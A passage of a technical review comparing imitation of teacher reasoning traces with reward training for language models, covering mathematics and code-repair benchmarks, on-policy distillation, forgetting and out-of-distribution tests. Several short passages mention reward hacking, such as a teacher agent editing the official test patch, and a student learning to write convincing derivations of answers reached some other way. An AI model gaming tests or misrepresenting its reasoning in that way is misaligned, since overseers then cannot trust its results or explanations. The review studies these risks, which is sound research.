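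Smaller student models may not benefit from such a set. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the s1 problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its average on four competition-level tests fell from 24.6% to 16.6%. With reward training on the same problems instead, the average was 24.5%.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, relied on the amount of data as well as its selection. Over four generations of their data, a 7B student's AIME 2024 score rose from 14.3% with 17,000 examples to 69.0% with 1.2 million, although the questions and the teacher also changed. They also trained the same 7B model on the s1 and LIMO collections, and their own data gave better results at every scale.

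The final student, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3% over twelve tests of mathematics, code and science. A similar-sized model trained with both SFT and rewards averaged 53.2%. Two reward-trained 7B models averaged 52.9% and 51.6%, and both had started from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, so their training also included imitation. The better of these two scored slightly higher than OpenThinker3-7B on AIME 2024, at 71.0%, but OpenThinker3-7B scored higher on AIME 2025, which the developers had kept out of their experiments.

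### Mathematics in 2026

All these comparisons pit one group's data and engineering against another's. A fairer test came in November 2026, when Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in both ways on the same mathematics problems. Reward training raised its average over five mathematics tests from 42.7% to 50.9%. SFT on a single correct trace per problem, about 15,000 traces in all, did about as well or slightly better. It made little difference on these tests whether the traces came from the larger Qwen3-14B or from the reward-trained model itself. (On subjects outside mathematics the SFT students did worse, until the researchers gave them as many traces as reward training had used.)

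Reward training after imitation can raise scores further. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 24.0% to 45.3%, and GRPO then raised it to 51.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 18.0% to 32.5% with SFT, then to 35.1% with GRPO. Imitation supplied 77% of the total gain for Qwen and 85% for Llama. A developer who stops after SFT can expect to score a few points lower than with both stages.

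The strongest models are still trained with rewards. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 97.0% on AIME 2025 for MAI-Thinking-1, which was trained extensively with rewards and without distillation from other companies' models. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.3% on that test, but MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them at a time, so the gap is weak evidence about which training method works better.

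A model that gets only SFT in one recipe may already have had reward training. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes training two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models on traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The 30-billion-parameter model got 1.2 million traces and then reward training. The 550-billion-parameter model got 477,642 traces and no reward training afterwards, but it started from a version that had already been trained with verifiable rewards.

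### Software repair

The strongest SFT-only results of 2026 appear to be in software repair, where an agent reads a code repository, edits files and runs commands over dozens of turns. The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects that human annotators have confirmed to be solvable. The agent must write a patch from the description of the issue, and it succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and no others break (*SERA*, 2026).

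Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, trained SWE-HERO-32B in two stages of SFT. The first stage used 300,000 traces in which the teacher could read and edit code but not run it. The second used 13,000 traces in which the teacher could also run the code and its tests. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, trained OpenThinkerAgent-32B on 100,000 traces to improve several kinds of agent work at once. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) gives scores for reward-trained agents of about the same size.

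| Agent | Starting model | Training | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-TRACE-30B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SFT, then reward | 63.5% |
| SWE-HERO-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SFT only | 62.2% |
| SWE-Master-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SFT, then reward | 61.4% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Qwen3-32B | SFT only | 54.0% |
| DeepSWE-32B-Preview | Qwen3-32B | Reward only | 42.2% |

The top three scores are close enough to call a tie, especially since each agent ran in different software, which affects the score. SWE-HERO-32B and SWE-Master-32B are the best pair to compare because they come from the same family of coding models, and the SFT-only agent is slightly ahead. Both score well below the best open models, such as the much larger MiniMax-M2.5, which resolves 80.2%.

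Reward training alone scored low because a model that almost never succeeds almost never earns a reward. Raoof and colleagues found this on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where applying reward training directly moved the average on three agent tests from 2.7% to 3.6%. After SFT on 10,000 traces, the average was 15.1%, and reward training then raised it to 21.7%.

Across a wider set of seven tests, this two-stage 8B model averaged 27.9%, against 27.4% for an 8B model trained only with SFT, but on 100,000 traces. The SFT-only model scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, with 38.9% against 31.9%. At this scale, the reward stage mostly substituted for collecting more traces. The researchers did not try reward training on the 32B model.

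### Doing without the outcome filter

Keeping only successful traces would create the selection pressure that makes tampering spread, but the evidence suggests that these scores mostly do not depend on it. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of verifying and filtering answers and found no significant improvement from any of them. Ludwig and colleagues kept second-stage traces whether or not the teacher had fixed the issue, and in the first stage the teacher could not run the tests. They did filter on conduct, discarding every trace in which the teacher edited a file that the official test patch changes.

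Hou and colleagues went further and deliberately added traces that ended in a wrong answer. These made up about 98,000 of the roughly 138,000 traces in their largest training sets. Students trained on these sets did better outside mathematics than students trained on only the 39,000 correct traces, and they matched or beat the reward-trained model on mathematics too. The researchers suggest that a trace with a wrong answer can still contain many correct steps. But the larger sets also had more text, so the result does not show that a wrong trace is as useful as a right one. Still, a developer worried about reward hacking may be able to leave out the filter with little or no loss in performance.

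### Why a student's mistakes can compound

The results on software repair are better than the theory of imitation would suggest. A student trained only on a teacher's text learns to continue from situations the teacher gets into, but at test time it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. *On-Policy Distillation*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves answer positions that a novice seldom reaches. Yu and colleagues call the problem exposure bias and consider it a built-in limitation of ordinary SFT.

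Suppose a task takes T steps, and that on familiar ground the student goes wrong at any given step with a small probability ε. Its first mistake leads to a situation that was absent from its training data, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case it never recovers, and every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step 1 then spoils T steps, a first mistake at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

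ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

which grows with T squared. A student that recovered immediately from every mistake would average only εT wrong steps.

A student that makes one mistake per 1,000 steps would average 0.1 wrong steps on a 100-step task if it always recovers, and up to about 5 if it never does. Doubling the task to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 and roughly quadruples the second to about 20.

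Actual students fall somewhere in between. Reasoning models often backtrack and correct errors, and a student can learn to do this from teacher traces that include an error and its correction. This may partly explain why long traces work as well as they do, and it is a reason to be cautious about removing every false start from the training data.

SFT can cause a model to drift even when the training text is the model's own. Thinking Machines sampled answers from Qwen3-32B and trained the same model on them, which in theory should have changed nothing. Its ability to follow instructions got worse at every practical learning rate. According to the company, any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates shift the model and the samples no longer match what it would produce.

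### On-policy distillation

The remedy is to let the student write and have the teacher mark its work. In on-policy distillation, the student attempts a problem and the teacher reads the attempt without writing one of its own. For each token, the trainer looks up the probability that the student gave it and the probability that the teacher would have given it in the same place. The penalty for the token is

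log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The average of this over text that the student writes is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's choices are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The word "reverse" distinguishes it from SFT, which averages over text that the teacher writes.

In the attempt at 17 × 6 that ended in 108, the student wrote "10 × 6 = 60; 7 × 6 = 48; so the answer is 108". If the student gave the second piece a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.001, the penalty for that piece is log(0.3 / 0.001), or about 5.7. The last piece is wrong too, but it follows from the earlier ones, so the teacher might give it the same probability as the student, which would make its penalty zero. GRPO would have penalised every piece equally, whereas on-policy distillation assigns the penalty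 to the step where the mistake happened, using text the student generated itself.

Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with SFT on 400,000 OpenThoughts problems, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Extrapolating from the SFT trend, the company estimated that SFT would need about 2 million problems to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used about 9 times less compute than SFT if the teacher's traces already existed, and about 30 times less if the developer had to generate them.

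The inspiration was a result from Alibaba's Qwen team, which had compared the two ways of continuing from the same kind of start:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on teacher traces | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| … then reward training | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| … then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Here distillation beat reward training with a tenth of the compute. Neither comparison includes the compute used to produce the teacher, where most of the compute-heavy search takes place. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reward, then distilled it into the model it had started from. Reward training took 70 steps, and distillation recovered the result in fewer than 10. The teacher scores every token, while a reward scores only the attempt as a whole.

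The method can also restore skills that SFT has damaged. When the company trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat data, the model's instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model raised the score to 83%, and the model kept what it had learned from the documents.

This training does not check the answer, so the student gains nothing by making a broken test pass unless the teacher would have done the same. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running language models, made this explicit in one experiment by setting the task reward to zero. But training still optimises the student's own samples against a score. The trainer uses the negative of the penalty as a reward for each token in an ordinary reinforcement learning update. In Thinking Machines' code, switching from standard reward training can take a single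 line.

The company describes this score as "unhackable", meaning that a low penalty always corresponds to behaviour the teacher considers likely. That behaviour is desirable only if the teacher's own behaviour is. LMSYS's teacher had learned through verifiable rewards to reason in about a third of the student's usual length, and the experiment was designed to pass that habit on to the student. The score also covers every token of the trace, so it puts as much direct pressure on the student's reasoning as SFT does. An auditor should record on-policy distillation as a recipe that uses optimisation but no outcome reward.

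### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

Most students score below their teachers, although a student that imitated its teacher perfectly would get the same scores. For example, SWE-HERO-32B resolves 62.2% of issues, while its teacher resolves 69.6%.

A student can outperform its teacher if its training data are better than the teacher's average attempt. One way to get such data is to sample many attempts at each problem and keep only the traces that reach the most common answer. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt and 86.7% when the most common of many answers is used, so a student trained only on the traces that agree with the majority might beat its teacher's single-attempt score. This method needs no answer key, but it still selects traces by their outcomes, and it would reinforce any error that most attempts share.

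Combining teachers can also produce a student that outperforms the reward-trained model on some tasks. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the traces came from the reward-trained model and the rest from Qwen3-14B, and the student did better than the reward-trained model on tasks outside mathematics.

The teacher can also have help that the student will not get. Cetin and colleagues gave a 7B model both the problem and its solution, and trained it to write an explanation connecting them. They rewarded explanations that made the solution likely under a small student model, provided that no step was too improbable under a student model given only the problem. After training on 17,000 problems, a 32B student of this teacher averaged 73.2% over three tests, compared with 71.5% for a student trained on DeepSeek-R1's polished traces. The 32B student solved 66.7% of AIME 2024 problems, while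 the model they built the teacher from solves only 10% unaided.

That is good evidence that a teacher does not need to be able to solve the problems it teaches. But the traces are poor examples to imitate from a safety standpoint. The teacher knows the answer in advance and is rewarded for making the route to it look natural, and the student then trains on this text as if it were its own thinking. The student might learn to write convincing derivations of answers it reached in some other way.

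Imitation requires an existing solution to learn from. When no model or person has one, the developer has to search for it. DeepSeek argues that human examples limit a model to human ways of thinking, and that surpassing human intelligence may still require larger-scale reward training. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate. It can train a fresh model to imitate its own reward-trained model, as Redwood Research proposes, but it still has to train the first model with rewards.

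Reward training also struggles on the hardest problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing from them. Deng and colleagues built a hybrid for problems that have an expert solution but are too hard for the student. It divides the solution into steps and rewards the student at each step for taking an action similar to the expert's. The student writes its own reasoning before each action, but that reasoning doesn't affect the reward. SFT on the 1,000 problems lowered the 7B model's average to 16.6%, whereas training on them with this method raised it to 27.6%.

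In on-policy self-distillation, the same model acts as both student and teacher, and the teacher sees the solution. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open reasoning models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families and found that it made them worse on long reasoning traces.

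## Whether skills learned from traces carry over to new tasks

Most of the scores so far come from tests much like the training problems, but models are also used on out-of-distribution tasks, which differ in kind from anything they trained on. Imitation is often said to prepare models badly for these tasks, as in the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes", where SFT (supervised fine-tuning) means imitation and RL (reinforcement learning) means reward training. In later experiments, much of the failure came from the data that the students copied, though the data that fixed it often came from reward-trained models.

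### Changing the rules after training

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model receives four cards and must make 24 using each number exactly once. In the navigation task V-IRL, it follows written directions through real city streets. Each task has a text version and an image version.

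The researchers changed one rule between training and testing, and the prompt always stated the rule in force. In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a 2, a 5 and a 7, the training rule allows 10 + 2 + 5 + 7 = 24. Under the test rule that sum is 27, so the model has to find another solution, such as 13 × 2 − (7 − 5). In the navigation task, the model was trained to turn by compass direction ("northeast") and tested on relative directions ("slightly right").

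SFT and reward training started from the same model and used the same amount of compute. All scores below are for the changed rule, and the navigation scores are the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
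| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changes in appearance had a similar effect. After the models trained only on black cards, the SFT model's score on red cards fell from 23.6% to 13.7%, while the reward-trained model's rose to 41.2%.

Reward training's success depended on other parts of the setup, however. It failed completely without some SFT first, because the original Llama model's answers were too long and unfocused to earn any reward. It also could not restore the performance of a model that had already had too much SFT. The card-playing model could try again after feedback from a checker. Reward training improved its score under the changed rule by 0.48 points with one check per problem, compared with 5.99 points with ten.

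### From mathematics to other subjects

Switching to a new subject changes a task more than switching to a new rule. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate correct traces from the larger Qwen3-32B and the other using a reward for each correct answer. They then tested both copies on three groups of four tests.

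| Average score | Starting model | After SFT | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Non-reasoning (conversation, instructions, common sense, spotting falsehoods) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for the reward-trained model on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

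SFT on mathematics helped with other reasoning, but almost all the gain came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. The model's programming score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. The large drop on non-reasoning tests is the main evidence for the slogan.

Some of that drop probably reflects a change in how the student writes. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the SFT student filled its response with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which asks whether statements are false. Random yes-or-no guessing would score far higher, so the student's answers were probably in a form the scorer couldn't parse. That is still a failure, but it is easier to fix than a loss of knowledge.

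To compare published models, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index: the average relative change on a group of tests, divided by the average relative change on mathematics and multiplied by 100. For example, the SFT student's non-reasoning scores fell by an average of 65%, while its mathematics scores rose by 157%, which gives an index of −41. The reward-trained model's index was +29.

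All nine published SFT models had a negative index on non-reasoning tests, but only one of the six reward-trained models did. That model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, scored −6.8, almost the same as the −6.7 of LIMO-32B, an SFT model. However, seven of the nine SFT models started from models already trained to follow instructions, while all six reward-trained models started from base models, which had fewer such skills to lose.

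### Instructions that never vary

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, the first of two direct replies to the slogan, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argued that SFT students fail on new rules because their training prompts never change. If the king always counts as 10, a student that reads the rule has the same loss as one that ignores it, so nothing in the training data makes the student keep reading the rule.

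Tests of whether skills carry over used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. In Sokoban, student models trained on answers without reasoning learned to reply "up", "down", "left" or "right". At test time the prompt renamed the moves, for example 1 for up and 2 for down. Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles with the old names and none with the new ones.

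The researchers then built a "fake" version, in which the prompt gave the new names but the scorer accepted only the old ones. The same student scored 93%, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction. This explanation did not fit every case. In the card game, Qwen scored 23% when face cards counted as 5 and only 1% on the fake version.

They tried two remedies. The first was to vary the prompts, using random words for the four moves and several values for the face cards. The second was to add reasoning traces. The table gives Qwen's success rates.

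| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Moves renamed 1–4 | Larger grid, two boxes | Cards, as trained | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% | 78% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Traces | 100% | 80% | 28% | 95% | 86% | 80% | 26% |
| Traces, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% | 96% | 89% | 84% | 29% |
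| Reward training | 90% | 69% | 10% | 93% | 80% | 69% | 22% |

Varied prompts taught the student to read the rule but did little for harder problems, while traces helped with both. In Sokoban, a student trained with traces and varied prompts on a 6 × 6 grid with one box solved 40% of puzzles on a 10 × 10 grid with two boxes. In the card game, the student handled numbers it had never seen in training, presumably because the traces showed how to search for an equation. The sixth column is the test from the original paper, which used answer-only examples and a single fixed rule.

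These results show that ordinary SFT can still work when a rule changes, but they are weaker evidence that it beats reward training. In Sokoban, moves were rewarded for matching the expert's, so equally good alternatives received almost no reward. The reward-trained version of the other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved only 43% of the puzzles it had trained on, which suggests that its training went badly. In the card game, where its training went well, the reward-trained model scored 37% with five cards, compared with 23% for the best SFT student.

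The traces also came from a version of Qwen3-8B that the researchers had trained with rewards on the same tasks, and the researchers discarded traces with wrong answers. By the criteria of the earlier audit, this method relies a good deal on reward.

### How often a student must see a method

Hou and colleagues replied to the claim about new subjects with a theorem and experiments. The theorem concerns a simplified setting in which each question can be solved by K methods, each leading to a different correct answer. A training prompt mixes clues to the methods with filler words. A test prompt contains the clue to only one method, so the model cannot use a more familiar one instead.

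The model has a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each prompt token gets. Before training, the model already maps each clue to its answer, so training only has to change which tokens it attends to. In the SFT data, one method accounts for a fixed share of the solutions to each question, while the share of every other method shrinks towards zero as K grows. Both kinds of training consist of one large update.

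With high probability, for long prompts and many methods, three results hold:

- Reward training generalises to every method, with an error rate of order 1/K³.
- SFT does equally well on any method that makes up at least 1/log K of the training solutions.
- SFT gets at most half the answers right when the test needs methods that make up no more than 1/K.

If K is 100, the two thresholds are about 22% and 1% (using natural logarithms and ignoring constants). The theorem does not cover shares between them. Since the shares must add up to 100%, at most four methods could reach 22%, so the guarantee for SFT can never cover all 100.

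The difference arises because SFT increases the attention on a clue according to how often the data use its method, whereas reward training gives every correct answer the same reward. But the theorem's assumptions favour reward training. It uses the exact average reward over all possible answers, so every method contributes to the update. In practice, a model samples a few attempts at each problem, and training can reinforce only the methods used in those attempts.

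Hou and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B twelve tests from other fields. The starting model averaged 33.8%, and reward training raised this to 43.8%. The SFT results depended on the number of traces and their source.

| Source of the traces | One correct trace per problem | As many traces as reward training used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a larger model | 34.9% | 36.7% |
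| The reward-trained model itself | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1% | 44.4% |

Matching the number of traces closed the gap only when most of them came from the reward-trained model. When the larger model was the only teacher, the student still trailed by 7 points. A second starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, showed the same pattern with a smaller gap of 2.8 points. The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than reward training, but that is about one standard error, so the result is better called a tie. The researchers trained each model only once, and the standard error does not include variation between training runs.

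Two related tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for about 70% of the original gap between the reward-trained model and the student with one Qwen3-14B trace per problem. Without them, the student trails by 3.0 points instead of 8.9. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should score about 10%, but the student scored 1.1% on it and 0.8% on MMLU-Pro+. As with HaluEval, scores so far below chance suggest that the scorer could not read many of the answers.

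The researchers attribute the benefit of more traces to better coverage of rare methods. They used another model to label the methods in each trace, found 138 in all, and counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. Larger sets covered more methods. A student trained without the traces that used rare methods used those methods 40 times in its correct answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 times for a student trained on the ordinary data. Training repeatedly on a smaller set, with the same total compute, worked less well than training on more distinct traces.

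This supports the idea behind the theorem, but not its threshold. The theorem depends on a method's share of the data, while the experiments measured the number of times the method appeared. Sampling ten times as many traces from the same teacher produces about ten times as many examples of a rare method but leaves its share unchanged. A developer who wants to raise the share has to select traces by the method they use or sample from more than one teacher.

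### Gaining a new skill and keeping an old one

The slogan combines two questions: whether training gives a model skills beyond its training tasks, and whether the model keeps the skills it already had. In the text navigation task, the starting model got 80.8% of steps right with relative directions. After SFT this fell to 1.3%, so the model had lost an existing skill. Reward training raised it to 91.8%. Huan's SFT student improved on other reasoning tasks but got worse on non-reasoning tasks, which a single average would have hidden.

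Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether learning a new task erodes old skills. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills such as common sense, programming and following instructions. Gentler training usually leads to less learning and less forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. The old skills barely changed with reward training but declined with SFT as the new skill improved, most sharply in models trained on mathematics.

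Their explanation is that reward training finds a solution close to what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A in 40% of its attempts and by method B in 10%, and gets the other 50% wrong. If it learns from its own correct attempts, it ends up using A 80% of the time and B 20%. The KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is

0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.4) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.1) = log 2 ≈ 0.69

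Now suppose the model imitates a teacher that always uses B. The divergence is log(1 / 0.1), or about 2.30. Both models answer correctly every time, but the second has moved more than three times as far. The first has moved as little as possible, because any behaviour that always passes a problem with pass rate P has a divergence of at least −log P, and keeping only the passing attempts in their old proportions achieves exactly that. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that policy-gradient training converges on the closest solution the model can represent.

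The divergence on the new task predicted how much a model would forget, whichever way it had been trained. In a toy task with images of digits, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in the language models 71%. (These figures use the divergence with the average taken over the original model's outputs. The direction in the example above did nearly as well in the toy task, at 93%.)

Three further experiments suggest that closeness matters, rather than reward itself:

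- In the toy task, the researchers worked out the set of correct labels closest to the starting model's behaviour. SFT on those labels forgot even less than reward training.
- SFT on the outputs of a reward-trained model retained old skills as well as reward training had.
- The researchers compared methods that learn from the model's own text with methods that learn from outside text, each with and without examples of failure. Learning from its own text reduced forgetting, and the examples of failure made little difference.

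This may also explain why a fixed rule did less harm under reward training. A reward for correct answers cannot teach a model to read a rule that never changes, but it also puts little pressure on a model that already reads the rule to stop. Keeping the student near its starting point is not a complete remedy, though. Lin and colleagues added penalties to SFT that did this, and they helped less with new instructions than varying the prompts did.

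A developer who wants to avoid outcome rewards can therefore still limit forgetting. They could distil a reward-trained model into the model it started from, as Redwood Research proposes for other reasons, or use on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines used to restore lost skill at following instructions. Both methods keep the student close to an earlier model, so they are likely to preserve that model's bad habits along with its skills. The evidence on forgetting comes from small models, and Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large shift on a new task disrupts performance on old ones, or whether the pattern holds in frontier models.

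### New combinations of familiar steps

A student model may be able to perform every step of a task and still fail when the steps come in an unfamiliar order. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* with 24 functions that transform a string of text and 10 ways of passing results between them. In one experiment, models trained on chains of three functions were tested on new chains of four. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) got 4.8% right. A further 300 steps of reward training on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and the same amount on chains of three raised it to 42.6%.

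In another experiment, the SFT model solved 83% of the three-step chains it had seen in training but only 22% of new ones. Reward training raised these scores to 98% and 55%.

Kong and colleagues argue that a single worked solution does not show which of its parts can be separated, so a student can learn two steps that always appear together as one block. In reward training, the model tries variations and is rewarded for the ones that work. The result also depends on the SFT data used beforehand. When that data left out some of the functions, the score on new three-step chains after reward training was 36% instead of 55%.

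This is the strongest evidence here that reward training adds something. However, the SFT model in the first comparison received no extra training to match the 300 steps, so the experiment does not show whether more varied traces could have had the same effect. The tasks are also artificial, which made it possible to know exactly which combinations were new.

### How to run the test

The first step is to measure the starting model on every test, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the student lost a skill or failed to gain it. The tests should then differ from the training tasks in several ways, since each difference can reveal a different weakness.

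| What changes | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The stated rule | Rename the moves in Sokoban | The student ignores instructions |
| The difficulty | Add a box, or a fifth card | It learned a shortcut that works only on easy cases |
| The combination of steps | Chain known functions in a new order | It learned whole solutions as blocks |
| The subject | Train on mathematics, test on science | Its methods are too narrow |
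| Nothing new, only old skills | Retest conversation and instructions | It has forgotten them |

When a test changes a task's rule, the developer should score each answer under both the new rule and the old one. A student model that fails under the new rule and passes under the old one has kept the skill but stopped following the prompt. In every test, the developer should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Adding a few examples of the required format to the prompt may fix many of the unreadable answers, and a student whose score improves this way had not lost the knowledge.

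A fair comparison between imitating traces and training on reward requires, among other controls, that both methods use the same starting model, problems and prompts. Any variation in the prompts should apply to both.

| Control | How a comparison goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Give the SFT student full reasoning traces | Chu and colleagues' answer-only examples showed no method to copy |
| Match distinct traces to attempts, as well as matching problems | Huan and colleagues' reward training made 16 attempts at each problem |
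| Report where the traces came from | Hou and colleagues' SFT students matched reward training only with a reward-trained teacher |
| Try several learning rates, and compare models that learned the task equally well | Huan and colleagues used one rate for each method, and the SFT rate was 50 times higher |
| Choose the final checkpoint on separate tests | Lin and colleagues chose theirs by the scores they reported, which flatters every method |
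| Check that the reward measures success | Lin and colleagues' Sokoban reward favoured one expert's moves |
| Repeat the training with different random seeds | Hou and colleagues could not measure variation between runs |

Training should continue well past the first drop in out-of-distribution scores. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that an apparent failure to generalise can result from stopping too early, poor data or a weak model.

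Small test sets can produce a gap by chance. If two models each solve about half of 100 puzzles, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. To detect a true difference of 5 points at two standard errors, the developer needs about 800 puzzles of each kind. That many are easy to produce for generated tasks such as Sokoban, and the developer can create new puzzles after training ends, so none can have leaked into the traces.

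## Choosing the teacher, the data, the model and the length of training

Stopping training too early is one of several ways to make imitation look worse than it is. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (April 2026), Ren, Wang and colleagues separately varied the length of training, the data and the size of the student model. Their results, together with a few newer studies of teacher models, explain much of the disagreement over whether SFT teaches skills that generalise.

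Their standard recipe trained Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B. The larger model generated several solutions to each of 20,480 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept one correct solution per problem, so the recipe includes one round of outcome filtering. Each solution had a long exploratory trace followed by a short step-by-step answer. The researchers trained the student on the full set eight times, with 256 examples per update, for a total of 640 updates. They then tested it on mathematics and on subjects outside the training data, including programming, science and following instructions.

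### Scores fall before they rise

The table gives averages over three training runs. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Updates | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) | Tokens per GPQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
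| 40 | 39.1% | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 (one pass) | 48.3% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 55.3% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 61.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 66.0% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

A quarter of the way through the first pass, the student's programming score had fallen by more than half and its instruction-following score by nearly half. After one full pass, the student was much better at mathematics than at the start but worse at following instructions, which is close to what Huan and colleagues reported for their SFT student. Its instruction-following score rose above its starting level only after about four passes.

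Much of the early fall probably comes from unfinished answers. The researchers capped answers at 32,768 tokens, so an average of 23,300 suggests that many hit the limit. The student seems to have learned to write long answers well before it learned to use the extra length productively. On one geometry problem, the student after 40 updates derived an equation it could not solve, noticed several times that it was stuck, and carried on until it ran out of tokens. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, solved it a second way, compared the two results, and corrected the error.

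The dip and recovery also appeared with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, with programming traces instead of mathematical ones, and in most of the other model families. But instruction following did not always recover, so a developer can't assume that more training will repair every loss. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model, improved from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench over the eight passes, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score also fell, from 51.1% to 46.9%.

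Too much training eventually hurts performance. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and trainers normally reduce it towards zero by the end of a run. With that reduction, sixteen passes did no general harm, and the AIME score reached 68.7%. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate and held it constant, AIME peaked at 56.7% after four passes and fell to 37.0% by the sixteenth. Over the same period, LiveCodeBench fell from 51.3% to 30.9% and answers grew longer again. Holding the normal learning rate constant caused only a mild late decline on some tests.

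Answer length is therefore an easy way to judge whether the student has trained for long enough. Long answers that are still getting shorter suggest it needs more training, while answers that get longer again after levelling off suggest it has had too much.

### Few traces many times, or many traces once

The student in that experiment got more updates and also saw the same examples repeatedly. To separate the two effects, the researchers fixed the number of updates at 640 and compared three schedules.

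| Distinct examples | Passes | Examples per update | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| About 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| About 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

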